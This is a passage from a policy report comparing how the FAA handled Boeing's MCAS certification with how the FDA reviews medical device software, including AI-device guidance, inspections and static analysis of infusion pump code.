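The first three describe decisions about what MCAS should do. The software used one sensor and repeated its commands because Boeing designed it that way, so the international panel wrote of errors in requirements and design. But MCAS did fail to meet some of Boeing's broader requirements. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure pointed to internal guidelines under which MCAS was not to interfere with the pilots' recovery from a dive. The detailed requirements conflicted with that aim whenever a sensor failed, and code that implemented them correctly would have the same flaw.

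A careful reader of the code could still have seen that MCAS used one sensor and, by comparing two versions, found the new low-speed values. But they could not have learned from the code that Boeing expected pilots to react within four seconds, or that one of its own pilots had taken more than ten.

A much shorter document would have been more useful. The House committee cites a coordination sheet dated 30 March 2016, seven pages long by its page numbers, which set out the requirements for Revision D. The sheet is also the committee's source for the test pilot's "catastrophic" verdict. An FAA engineer could have read it in half an hour and then asked Boeing why four seconds was a safe assumption.

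The safety assessment contained another weakness that nobody could have found in the code. The "Hazardous" rating for manoeuvres outside normal flight meant that the probability of a false activation could be no more than one in ten million per flight hour. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range. The system itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours:

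1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The international panel objected to the one-in-a-thousand figure. It came from guidance on selecting flight tests, and in the panel's view the FAA had not intended it for this kind of calculation.

The missing sensor warning is the only issue on the FAA's list that comparing the software with its specification should have caught. The approved design included an alert for when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on most of the aircraft Boeing delivered because the software tied it to an optional cockpit display. A reviewer who followed that requirement through to a test on an aircraft without the display would have found the fault. A review of code and tests would have had some value, but it was not the best way to discover the danger of MCAS.

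### What Boeing's designees knew

Some of Boeing's designees had identified the main dangers before the FAA certified the aircraft. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a designee raised concerns about repeated activations and false sensor data. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the House committee found that the designee did not pass them to the FAA.

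The committee documented four instances in which designees failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013 Boeing adopted a plan to play down MCAS, partly to avoid a "greater certification and training impact", and one designee agreed with it. Another designee knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft without a working sensor alert and did not tell the FAA. The committee acknowledged that not all of this conduct broke FAA rules.

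Pressure from the employer is probably part of the explanation. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its designees, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also discouraged contact with the FAA. Designees had to try to resolve concerns inside the company first. They could contact the FAA directly only with technical questions about the agency's methods, and they had to give Boeing a summary of the conversation.

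Concerns about the independence of designees extended beyond MCAS. HSToday reported that Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases that included allegations of undue pressure on designees. A whistleblower, Richard Kucera, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had been responsible for testing General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf and also for preparing them to pass those tests. The Department of Transportation OIG concluded in its 2021 audit that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent.

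### How Boeing and the FAA explained the failure

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The inspector general agreed that they had followed the established process. The Republican leaders of the House committee took a similar view in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement* and blamed assumptions that now needed re-evaluation. The committee's Democratic staff saw compliance as evidence against the process, because two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed within five months.

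Whether the original design complied with the rules is disputed. The FAA has released a safety analysis in which Boeing stated that all single failures of the stabiliser trim system met the rules. The Senate committee's paper argues that MCAS broke a rule requiring an aircraft to remain safe after a single failure without exceptional skill from the pilot. The answer depends largely on how quickly one expects an ordinary pilot to recognise the fault.

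Accounts also differ on how much Boeing concealed. The Transportation Department's general counsel, Steven Bradbury, stressed that the FAA relies on "complete, candid information from manufacturers". Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues that Boeing hid nothing in the MCAS safety assessment and openly stated its faulty reasoning. That defence has some support, because FAA test pilots knew about the low-speed extension, but it does not explain why Boeing withheld the revised hazard assessment.

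It also does not cover what Boeing told the FAA group that decided on pilot training. In a 2021 deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing admitted deceiving that group about when MCAS could activate. It also acknowledged that an employee who had discovered the wider range wrote, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Judge David Tatel quoted the admission in his opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023). A Texas jury acquitted the employee of fraud in 2022.

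### The 2020 Act and delegation since

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. A company seeking a type certificate for an airliner must now give the FAA safety-critical information even if the FAA has delegated the related work. This includes the design details and failure modes of any system that operates the flight controls without a command from the crew. The requirement would cover MCAS no matter how Boeing rated the severity of its failures. The company must also submit the system's safety assessment and report any later change that would materially alter its submissions, a requirement that would have covered Revision D.

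A company that knowingly breaks these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Delaying an airliner costs far more, so the FAA's power to withhold the aircraft's certificate probably remains the stronger threat. The Act also requires the FAA to revoke an airline pilot's certificate if the holder knowingly makes false statements about safety-critical information on a manufacturer's behalf.

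The Act limits delegation but does not end it. If the failure of a design feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates a compliance finding or the review of a safety assessment. Routine tasks are exempt. The FAA must approve new members of a manufacturer's unit, and the company may not forbid them to talk to FAA staff. Supervisors who interfere with unit members' work can face penalties.

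An expert panel required by the Act reported on Boeing's safety culture in February 2024. According to The Air Current, the panel found that a reorganisation of Boeing's unit had reduced the opportunities for interference with designees. The FAA says on its page *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

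The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it also allowed Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787, alternating weeks with the FAA. These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had withdrawn Boeing's power to issue them in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. This power is separate from the delegation of design findings that mattered for MCAS.

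As of June 2026, the inspector general still listed two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open. One asks the FAA to update its rule for new versions of old aircraft so that it deals properly with added technology. The other concerns the FAA group that assesses pilot training. That group had never learned how powerful MCAS had become.

### The secret recertification file

Boeing redesigned MCAS, and the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. While the FAA was still deciding, the passenger group FlyersRights requested the documents the agency was relying on. The FAA found more than 100. It released some but withheld or redacted most under Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information. FlyersRights sued, and six aviation safety experts supported the group in court.

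FlyersRights accepted that Boeing customarily kept such information private, but argued that Boeing could not have expected secrecy. The head of the FAA had promised transparency, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The D.C. Circuit ruled in June 2023 that these general statements fell far short of an explicit promise to release the documents. FAA policy prohibited staff from releasing an applicant's proprietary data without written permission.

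The group's other arguments also failed. It sought the FAA's own comments on Boeing's submissions, but Tatel accepted that releasing these would reveal Boeing's information. It argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance were a kind of secret law, but the court disagreed because Boeing had developed them for one aircraft and they bound nobody else. FlyersRights also asked for whatever the FAA could separate from the confidential parts. A Boeing paralegal had stated that even the tables of contents would give competitors a "roadmap" to Boeing's methods, and the court found that the FAA had justified its redactions.

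Independent engineers therefore could not repeat the analysis behind the decision to let the aircraft fly. They had the FAA's published account and its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), in which experts chosen by the agency evaluated the redesigned system. Neither could fully replace the underlying test data. Those data mattered because Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, the same question on which the original certification had gone wrong.

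## What medical device makers submit to the FDA about their software

The FDA reviews the software in a medical device mainly by reading the premarket submission, a file the maker sends before the device goes on sale. The FAA, by contrast, leaves most of a company's software records with the company and looks at a sample. An FDA reviewer therefore usually starts with more documents than an FAA engineer does, and the FDA keeps them.

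### Routes to market

Sarata, in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes an industry whose products range from bandages to pacemakers. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, with Class III the highest. Many low-risk devices need no submission at all. The others reach the market by three main routes:

- **510(k) clearance** is for a device that resembles one already on sale. The maker has to show that the two are "substantially equivalent", which means that they have the same intended use and that any new technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.
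- **De Novo classification** is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA can set special controls, which later devices of the same kind must also meet.
- **Premarket approval** is for Class III devices. The maker has to supply valid scientific evidence, including clinical evidence if necessary, that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

On all three routes the maker must wait for the FDA's decision before selling the device. A reviewer who finds the file inadequate can send questions and put the review on hold until the maker answers them. If the maker doesn't answer, the FDA can treat the submission as withdrawn or refuse it. Like the FAA, the FDA does not first have to prove that the software is dangerous.

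Makers have a strong reason to answer the FDA's questions because the agency can delay a sale. The agency is under some pressure too, because it has agreed with the industry on performance goals for its reviews, set out in *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*.

### Basic and Enhanced documentation

*Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), which replaced a 2005 document, is the FDA's main guidance on software. It makes recommendations, so a maker may submit different documents if they satisfy the law. It also lets the maker choose how to develop its software. A higher documentation level mainly means that the FDA sees more of the maker's work, whereas a higher software level under DO-178C means that the company has to do more work.

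The FDA has two levels of documentation for device software, Basic and Enhanced. A submission needs Enhanced documentation if a fault in any of the device's software functions could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury to the patient, the user or someone nearby. "Probable" excludes purely hypothetical risks. Other devices with software need only Basic documentation.

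The maker must judge the risk before considering any measures to reduce it. For example, the maker of a hospital pump could not claim the Basic level by arguing that an alarm would alert a nurse. The maker must also consider foreseeable misuse and the risk that poor cybersecurity would let someone interfere with the device.

The guidance gives 27 examples. One is a hip prosthesis with no software, and the other 26 are split evenly between the two levels. The Enhanced examples include pacemakers, ventilators and software that warns of sepsis in critical care, and the Basic examples include forehead thermometers and electric breast pumps.

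Some classifications depend heavily on what the maker says the device is for. A phone-based test that tracks eye movements for signs of concussion is Basic, partly because the maker intends it as an aid rather than a standalone diagnosis. Class III devices are usually Enhanced, but the FDA puts one implanted blood-pressure sensor at the Basic level because its software runs on an external reader and the serious dangers come from the implant.

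The maker proposes the documentation level and explains its choice. This resembles the arrangement that failed with the 737 MAX, where Boeing's view of a hazard influenced how closely the FAA examined it. The FDA has some protection against the same mistake because it receives the maker's risk assessment at both levels and can ask for more information if the reasoning looks weak.

The FDA is also wary of the kind of calculation Boeing used. It warns that engineers often cannot estimate the probability of a software failure, and that an unrealistically low estimate can lead to the wrong safety measures. If a maker uses a worst-case figure, the FDA says to set the probability at 1, which means assuming the software will fail and concentrating on the consequences.

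### What a reviewer would know about an insulin pump

The insulin pump described at the start would almost certainly be Enhanced, since the FDA puts hospital infusion pumps and continuous glucose monitors at that level. The table shows what the maker would submit, and what would change if the pump were Basic.

| Document | What the reviewer would hold at the Enhanced level | Difference at the Basic level |
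|---|---|---|
| Software description | What the program does, what it receives (glucose readings) and what it sends out (commands to the motor) | None |
| Risk management file | Hazards, such as an overdose after a sensor failure, with the measures against each and the remaining risk | None |
| Requirements specification | What the program must do, such as stop the insulin if readings are missing | None |
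| Architecture diagrams | The parts of the system and the data that pass between them | None |
| Design specification | How each part of the program carries out its requirements | Stays with the maker |
| Development and maintenance practices | A summary and the full plans for controlling versions and maintaining the software | Summary only |
| Test records | Procedures, expected results and actual results for single units of code, for units working together and for the whole system | Full records for the whole system, and a summary of the rest |
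| Version history | The versions tested, with dates and changes | None |
| Unresolved anomalies | Known defects that the maker has left in the software, and why | None |

The maker also submits a statement explaining its choice of level. It can give the reviewer a declaration that it complies with the relevant parts of IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software, instead of its development and maintenance plans.

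Several things would be missing from the file even at the Enhanced level:

- the source code
- a copy of the running program
- a complete table linking every requirement to its design, code and tests
- a record of every version that the programmers built

The FDA used to ask for a separate analysis of those links but dropped that request in 2023. Officials said they would look for the links in the other documents instead, according to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers. They most wanted to trace each safety-critical risk to the test of the measure meant to control it. They wanted the version history to cover the main versions used in testing, not every edit to the code.

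Suppose the pump gives an overdose when a sensor fails in the same second as a battery alarm. A reviewer could look for that combination in the risk file and in the tests of units working together. Neither would include it if the maker had never thought of it. The reviewer might still notice the gap by asking how the architecture handles two alarms at once, but would not have the code containing the fault. At the Basic level, the reviewer would also lack the design specification and most of the detailed test results.

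The file is better suited to finding the kind of change that the FAA missed in MCAS. A maker modifying a device that the FDA has already cleared should point out the important software changes since that clearance, mark the differences in the requirements, and identify the affected parts of the architecture. If the maker describes the change honestly, a reviewer would not have to piece it together from many revised documents.

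### Does the FDA ever expect source code?

The documents that the guidance recommends submitting do not include source code. The guidance mentions source code only as something for the maker to check. Programmers may inspect it, trace it to the design specification and consult it when deciding which tests to repeat after a change.

A manufacturer's representative asked about source code at the webinar, because the guidance mentions tracing test cases to it. Justin Post, an FDA policy analyst, replied that reviewers examine documentation. "We're not looking at source code," he said. The agency wanted to see at least that each requirement had a test. He added that if reviewers found problems, they could ask for more.

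The FDA does not routinely expect source code, but it may request any additional information it needs to evaluate a submission, and nothing in the guidance excludes code. A reviewer with a particular reason could therefore ask for it. The agency has analysed the code of infusion pumps, but as part of its work on devices that had already caused problems.

The maker must also keep records that it does not submit, including the design specification of a Basic device, and FDA inspectors can examine them at the factory. Since February 2026 the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device makers. This changed some of the terms in the 2023 guidance, but the FDA still listed the guidance as final in August 2026.

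### Suppliers with secrets to keep from their customers

A device maker may not have all the information that the FDA wants. It may buy a component from a supplier that will explain it to the FDA but not to the device maker. The FDA created the device master file for this situation, and the supplier sends this confidential file directly to the agency. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defines it as a "reference source" that may describe a facility, process, method or component.

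The FDA's *Device Master Files* explains how the arrangement works:

1. The supplier sends the file to the FDA. The agency prescribes no particular contents, but the file must have substance and include something that the supplier could reasonably regard as a trade secret or confidential business information.
2. The FDA acknowledges the file and gives it a number.
3. The supplier writes a letter of authorisation and gives it to the customer. The letter identifies the file, the customer's device and the type of submission, and it can restrict how the FDA uses the file.
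4. The customer includes the letter in its own submission.
5. The FDA reviewer reads the master file together with the submission. The agency may also inspect the supplier's operations.

The supplier cannot withdraw its authorisation once the FDA has used the file and approved the customer's device. Otherwise, the supplier could remove part of the evidence for a device that patients were already using.

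The customer takes a risk by relying on a file it cannot read. If the file is incomplete or wrong, the FDA may object to the customer's submission. If the supplier later changes its product, the customer may be selling a device that differs from the one the FDA approved, so the FDA tells suppliers to notify their customers before making changes. The FDA consults a master file but does not approve it, whereas an aircraft equipment supplier with its own FAA authorisation has an approval for its equipment.

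Software vendors can also use master files to tell the FDA how they developed and tested a program without disclosing those details to the device makers that buy it. The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) describes this option for generally available software whose development the device maker does not fully control, such as an operating system.

The device maker remains responsible for the safety of the whole device, including the parts it bought. At both documentation levels, it must identify the exact version of the software, explain why it suits the device and assess the risks. It must also submit test plans, test results and a current list of known defects. If it allows customers to use several versions of the software, it should validate the device with each one.

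At the Enhanced level, the maker must also give the FDA assurance that the vendor's development methods were good enough for this use, for example by reviewing the vendor's methods and records. It must show how it would keep the device working if the vendor changed the software or stopped supporting it. If the maker cannot give assurance about the vendor's methods and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the FDA warns that the software may be unsuitable for the device, so a vendor that refuses to show its records to anyone may lose the sale.

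The FDA accepts that "black-box" tests, which examine a program's outputs without looking inside, can support some claims about the program, but they only partly substitute for access to its internals. When a maker adds new off-the-shelf software to an existing product, it cannot know all the paths through that software, so the FDA wants the maker to retest the whole system in case the new component has caused problems elsewhere in it.

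### Secrecy rules at the FDA

The Freedom of Information Act applies to master files as well as to submissions, so suppliers should mark what they consider secret.

The FDA's regulation on business secrets (21 CFR 20.61) covers the same information as Exemption 4 and uses the same narrow definition of a trade secret. A company can mark material as exempt when submitting it or within a reasonable time afterwards, but the marking expires after ten years. If the FDA intends to release material that the company may consider secret, the company has five working days to object after the FDA notifies it.

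Under section 807.95, which covers 510(k) submissions, a maker that has kept its plans confidential can ask the FDA to conceal even the existence of its submission for a time, because news of a coming product launch can be valuable to a rival. Section 814.9 covers premarket approval and normally keeps the existence of an application secret until the FDA decides on it, unless the maker has already revealed it. The protected file includes any master file that the application refers to.

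After deciding on a premarket approval application, the FDA must publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind its decision. Another company cannot use that summary to establish the safety or effectiveness of its own device. Outsiders cannot repeat the full analysis, but they have a legal right to an account of the evidence.

Congress has also added a criminal prohibition specific to the FDA's work. Section 331(j) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to reveal a trade-secret method or process obtained under listed parts of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, or to use it for their own advantage. The information may still be disclosed to officials of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, and to courts hearing cases under the Act. The section does not authorise withholding information from Congress.

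This prohibition is in one way broader than the general Trade Secrets Act because it applies to "any person," so it can reach outside experts as well as federal employees. It also covers using a secret without disclosing it. But it protects only methods and processes that qualify as trade secrets, so a maker's sales forecasts would need protection from another rule.

Section 708 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA share confidential business information with outside contractors. The contractor must need the information for contract work related to administering the Act, and must take the security precautions the agency prescribes. Under FDA regulations, the FDA and the contractor must sign a written agreement before the contractor sees anything. Where appropriate, the agreement should cover who may see the material, how the contractor stores, copies and destroys it, how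 long the contractor may keep it, and whether subcontractors may handle it. The FDA can therefore hire a laboratory to examine a device maker's confidential information without the maker first negotiating its own confidentiality agreement with the laboratory.

### Devices that use AI

The American Hospital Association has counted more than 1,240 devices using AI that the FDA has let onto the market, most of them in the past three years, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Many come through the ordinary routes. An AI device can be substantially equivalent to a device without AI if the two have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

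The 2023 software guidance asks makers which machine-learning methods they used, where their data came from and what they did about possible bias. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft issued that January, goes much further. For each model in the device, the maker would explain:

- the inputs, outputs, architecture and parameters
- how it trained the model, including the main settings and a summary of how training progressed
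- any model trained earlier that it built on, the data used to train that model and how the maker obtained it
- how it chose any thresholds, such as the score at which the device reports a disease

The description should be detailed enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". No comparable test applies to conventional software, and a rival who obtained such a description would know much of how to build the product. "Parameters" normally means a model's learned weights, but here the word appears in a list of things to explain, so a maker could probably comply without handing over a file of weights that a reviewer could run.

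The requirement about earlier models could be difficult to meet for a device maker that builds on another company's general-purpose model, because the model's developer may not reveal its training data. A master file could solve this if the developer agreed to submit one.

The FDA also wants makers to describe the source, size and limitations of their data, how they cleaned the data, who labelled them and how they settled disagreements between labellers. Makers would have to keep the test data away from the people developing the model, and these data should generally come from different clinical sites. The FDA suggests that at least three sites in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. Makers should break down their results by age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease and equipment, because a good average can hide poor performance in one group.

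The maker runs these tests itself, and the FDA reviews the plans and results. The agency therefore wants to know exactly which version the maker tested, so that nobody can adjust the model after seeing the test data and then present the results as independent. For a device that helps doctors interpret images, the most important test may compare how well doctors perform with and without it.

In July 2026 the FDA still marked the draft guidance "Draft" and "Not for implementation", and an FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority lists. According to RAPS, two industry associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, have objected that the draft focuses on complex AI and neglects simpler systems. They also want the FDA to make the draft consistent with its other AI guidance.

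### Updating a model without a new submission

A maker may want to retrain its model every few months as it collects more data. If each important change needed a new submission, patients could wait a long time for improvements. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve or clear a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it plans to make. The maker can then make changes consistent with the plan without a new 510(k) or a supplement to its premarket approval.

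In August 2025, the FDA published *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, its final guidance on these plans for AI devices. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a plan describes what the maker will modify and how it will assess the modifications.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for disease in photographs of the retina. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on new photographs, provided that the new version detects at least 90 per cent of diseased eyes in a test set that the developers have not used. The plan also limits how many healthy eyes the software may wrongly flag. A new version that meets both conditions can go to clinics without another FDA review. The plan would not cover changing the software to look for a different disease.

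So the FDA reviews the method and the pass mark once, and the maker decides whether each new version has passed. The agency can require the maker to meet performance standards for changes under the plan, give notice if the device stops working as intended, and include instructions for safe use as the device changes. But it may not see an update's test results before patients are exposed to the update.

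A model can also become less accurate without any update, because the patients or the equipment change. In its draft AI guidance, the FDA encourages makers to include a plan for monitoring performance after sale, but it generally does not require one for a 510(k). It can require monitoring as a special control for a De Novo device or as a condition of premarket approval.

Device makers have resisted additional checks at this stage. Industry groups told the FDA that its existing quality rules were enough to monitor AI devices. Others have proposed that independent laboratories evaluate the devices in use. AdvaMed questions whether such laboratories would add anything to the FDA's oversight and warns of higher costs and new risks to data security and intellectual property, according to 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*.

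## FDA inspections and the analysis of infusion pump source code

A premarket submission normally leaves out the source code and many of the maker's internal records, but the FDA has other ways to see them. It can inspect the factory, demand records without a visit and investigate a device that has harmed patients. In 2010 it also offered to check the source code of infusion pumps before their makers applied to sell the pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids into a patient's body.

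### Entry, records and refusal

The FDA's inspection power comes from section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (Title 21 of the U.S. Code). Inspectors who present their credentials and a written notice may enter a device factory at reasonable times and inspect it within reasonable limits. They may examine everything there that bears on a possible violation of the Act, including "records, files, papers, processes, controls, and facilities". Section 704 does not mention source code, but "files" is broad enough to include it. The section excludes prices, financial data, some research data, and most sales and personnel data.

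Under the U.S. Code (2006), this power covered device makers' records only for "restricted devices", whose sale the FDA limits, for example to people with a prescription. It now covers devices in general.

In December 2022 Congress also let the FDA require device makers to send records before an inspection or instead of one, a power it already had over drug makers, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The agency must describe the records it wants and give its reasons, and the company pays to supply them. The FDA can still visit afterwards. If it obtained source code this way, it would hold a copy.

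The 2022 law also confirmed that inspectors may enter the premises of contractors that helped to prepare a submission or analysed its studies, copy the relevant records and access the computer systems that hold them. This power would probably not cover a vendor that sold the device maker an ordinary operating system but did no work on the submission. For that software, the FDA would still depend on a master file or the device maker's own checks.

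The FDA can accredit outside organisations to inspect makers of Class II and Class III devices. An eligible maker chooses an inspector from the FDA's list. The inspector must keep what it learns confidential from everyone except the FDA, and it cannot have financial ties to the makers or suppliers of products that the FDA regulates. The FAA's designees, by contrast, may work for the company they assess.

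A company that refuses an inspection commits an offence under section 301 of the Act. A first conviction can bring up to a year in prison, a fine or both. The Act also treats a device as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection. Both provisions give the FDA strong leverage over a maker even after it has allowed the device onto the market.

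### Internal audits since February 2026

Until 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rule exempted three kinds of record from inspection: internal quality audits, audits of suppliers, and reviews in which senior managers assess the company's quality system. The Quality Management System Regulation, which replaced that rule, contains no such exception. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that inspectors may now read all three.

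An internal auditor may have warned that programmers were changing code without repeating the tests. A supplier audit may describe how a vendor develops software that the device maker cannot examine line by line. Some of the most important information about MCAS was in internal Boeing documents that never reached the FAA. A device maker would now find it harder to keep a similar document from an inspector.

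The FDA argued that the change would not burden companies much, because many already show these records to other regulators. *FDA inspections internal audit and management review* reproduces a passage of the final rule in which the agency added that inspectors could already see the complaints and defects that managers discussed and the corrective actions that followed audits. The main gain is therefore access to the company's own judgement of its problems. But auditors may write less frankly if they expect the FDA to read their reports.

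Inspectors will request these files in some inspections, including those that precede a device's approval, according to FDA Law Blog's *Another QMSR Town Hall*. In others, they will decide based on what they find. If they discover a problem with a device's design, for example, they may check how internal auditors had assessed design work. An FDA official quoted in RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* likewise said that the agency needs a reason to look.

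The new access also covers records from before February, according to an FDA official quoted by The FDA Group, a consultancy. A lawyer interviewed for RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on QMSR information* pointed out that inspectors can now cite a company for problems they find in these files.

### Why the FDA turned to pump software

From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps. The reports included more than 500 deaths, according to FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010). A report does not prove that the pump caused the harm. American hospitals and other healthcare facilities had more than two million external pumps in 2006. That is roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps, although the reports also covered pumps used at home.

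Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same five years. The FDA put 14 in Class I, its most serious category, which means a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. Another 70 were in Class II, which covers temporary or reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm. The problems affected many manufacturers and types of pump.

Some makers blamed nurses for entering the wrong numbers. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) acknowledged user errors but attributed many of the problems to poor design and engineering, which could also cause those errors. Some pumps failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong. Some displays did not make clear whether the nurse should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. One pump had a fault called "key bounce" and occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros, which could turn a dose of 10 into 100.

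The FDA had dealt with faulty infusion pumps case by case, and it concluded that this had not worked. In April 2010 it published draft guidance for the whole industry and wrote to every infusion pump manufacturer. It offered to have its software experts analyse a manufacturer's source code before the premarket review of a new or modified pump, so that the manufacturer could correct any faults before applying for clearance.

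The offer was voluntary. The FDA's confidentiality rules would protect the code, but manufacturers had reason to hesitate because the agency might find faults that delayed the product. No public record appears to show how many companies accepted, or whether any did. *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the FDA's own account of the results, reports how many factories the agency inspected and how many submissions took part in a pilot programme, but not how many companies sent code.

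### Finding faults without running the program

The FDA's experts specialised in static analysis, in which a computer searches source code for faults without running the program. Here is a simple fault of the kind it can find:

```
int doses[10];
int alarm_on = 1;

for (int i = 0; i <= 10; i++)
    doses[i] = 0;
```

The first line reserves ten spaces in memory, numbered 0 to 9, for a record of recent doses. The second switches on an alarm by storing the number 1 in `alarm_on`. The programmer wanted the last two lines to clear the ten doses but typed `<=` instead of `<`, so the loop runs eleven times. On the last pass it writes a zero into whatever comes next in memory. If that is `alarm_on`, the pump switches off its alarm. Engineers call this error a buffer overflow.

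Tests could easily miss it, because the next space in memory may hold nothing important in the version the testers use, and the pump will then seem to work correctly.

A static analysis tool reads the code and replaces actual values with symbols that stand for all the values a variable might have. It follows the possible paths through the program and records information about each variable. In this example, it would detect that `i` can reach 10 although the last space is number 9, and it would warn the programmer. Such tools can also look for memory the program never releases, variables it uses before giving them a value, and race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

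According to Medical Device Network, a race condition in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine led to massive overdoses for six patients between 1985 and 1987, three of whom died. An unusual sequence of keystrokes triggered the fault. The insulin pump that gives an overdose when a sensor fails in the same second as a battery alarm might also have a race condition. If so, a static analysis tool might find the fault even if nobody had thought to test that combination.

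The FDA has described these tools as tracing all possible paths through a program, but Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis* states that neither testing nor static analysis can cover every path, although static analysis can cover many more than testing can. The tools also produce false alarms because they lack some of the programmer's knowledge of how the device works, so someone has to check each warning.

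### What the FDA's laboratory found

The FDA's Laboratory of Software Engineering first used static analysis mainly to investigate devices that had already failed. When a failure causes or could cause serious injury or death, the manufacturer must find the cause and report it to the FDA. If the agency doubts the manufacturer's explanation, it may investigate for itself. Software failures are often hard to reproduce, so investigators had to read the code by hand, with no previous knowledge of the program. Raoul Jetley of the FDA and Paul Anderson of GrammaTech, which sells static analysis tools, described this problem in an article excerpted in GrammaTech's *FDA’s Use of CodeSonar® Detailed in Embedded Systems Design*.

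Analyzing a device's source code can be an enormous task. *A Formal Methods-based verification approach to medical device software analysis* (Jones, Jetley and Abraham, 2010) reports that some infusion pumps contain more than 170,000 lines of code, and advanced pacemakers up to 80,000.

Medical Design Briefs' *Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects* gives the most detailed figures from an investigation. FDA staff used GrammaTech's CodeSonar tool to examine the 200,000 lines of code in a widely used device that had failed. The manufacturer already knew of 118 bugs from complaints. CodeSonar found 82 of them, or about 70 per cent, and 45 errors that nobody had reported.

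Mobility Engineering describes an FDA case study, possibly of the same device, in which CodeSonar found more than 100 defects behind critical functions. The analysis took 210 person-hours, or just over five weeks of full-time work for one person, which the FDA considered much faster than a fully manual review. This is little work compared with developing a pump or recalling thousands of them.

These results are encouraging but incomplete. Anderson wrote the *Medical Design Briefs* article, so the best figures come from the company selling the tool. The article does not name the device or explain how serious the 45 new errors were. Neither account gives the number of false alarms, which largely determines how much staff time a regulator would need. Jetley told Medical Device Network that the technology then available could not completely eliminate either false alarms or missed faults.

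The 70 per cent figure also measures only how well the tool found known software bugs, not design mistakes like those in MCAS. The National Academies attribute problems in medical device software largely to poor systems engineering, especially in setting requirements and studying how people use the device. A static analysis tool would rarely detect either kind of mistake.

The laboratory tried to address some of these problems through the Generic Infusion Pump project, a collaboration with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the Fraunhofer Center in Maryland. The collaborators published a hazard analysis, a software model and safety specifications for an imaginary pump that delivers painkillers. Manufacturers could adapt these to check their own software, and the FDA could share much of what it had learned about pumps without revealing anyone's code.

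### The safety assurance case

The FDA did not go on to require source code. Jetley said the agency would encourage static analysis but would not require any particular technique. According to "CDRH Software Forensics Lab," an article in the trade publication *The Gray Sheet*, the FDA hoped that manufacturers would eventually pay for this kind of work themselves.

The FDA's final guidance on infusion pumps, issued in December 2014, follows this approach. It recommends that makers submit a static analysis of all the software in the pump system. For each known defect the maker leaves in place, the submission should identify its location in the code, explain how to fix it and provide evidence that the maker searched for similar mistakes elsewhere. If the pump recommends doses, the maker should also submit the formula and define every parameter in it. The FDA therefore receives the results of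 the code analysis and any dose formula, but not the code itself.

The guidance recommends presenting the evidence as a safety assurance case, a structured argument that the pump is safe for its intended use. The maker makes a claim, argues for it and supports the argument with evidence. For the insulin pump, one claim might be that a failed sensor cannot cause an overdose. The argument would be that the pump detects missing readings and stops the insulin, even while another alarm is sounding. The evidence might include tests in which engineers disconnected the sensor during a battery alarm.

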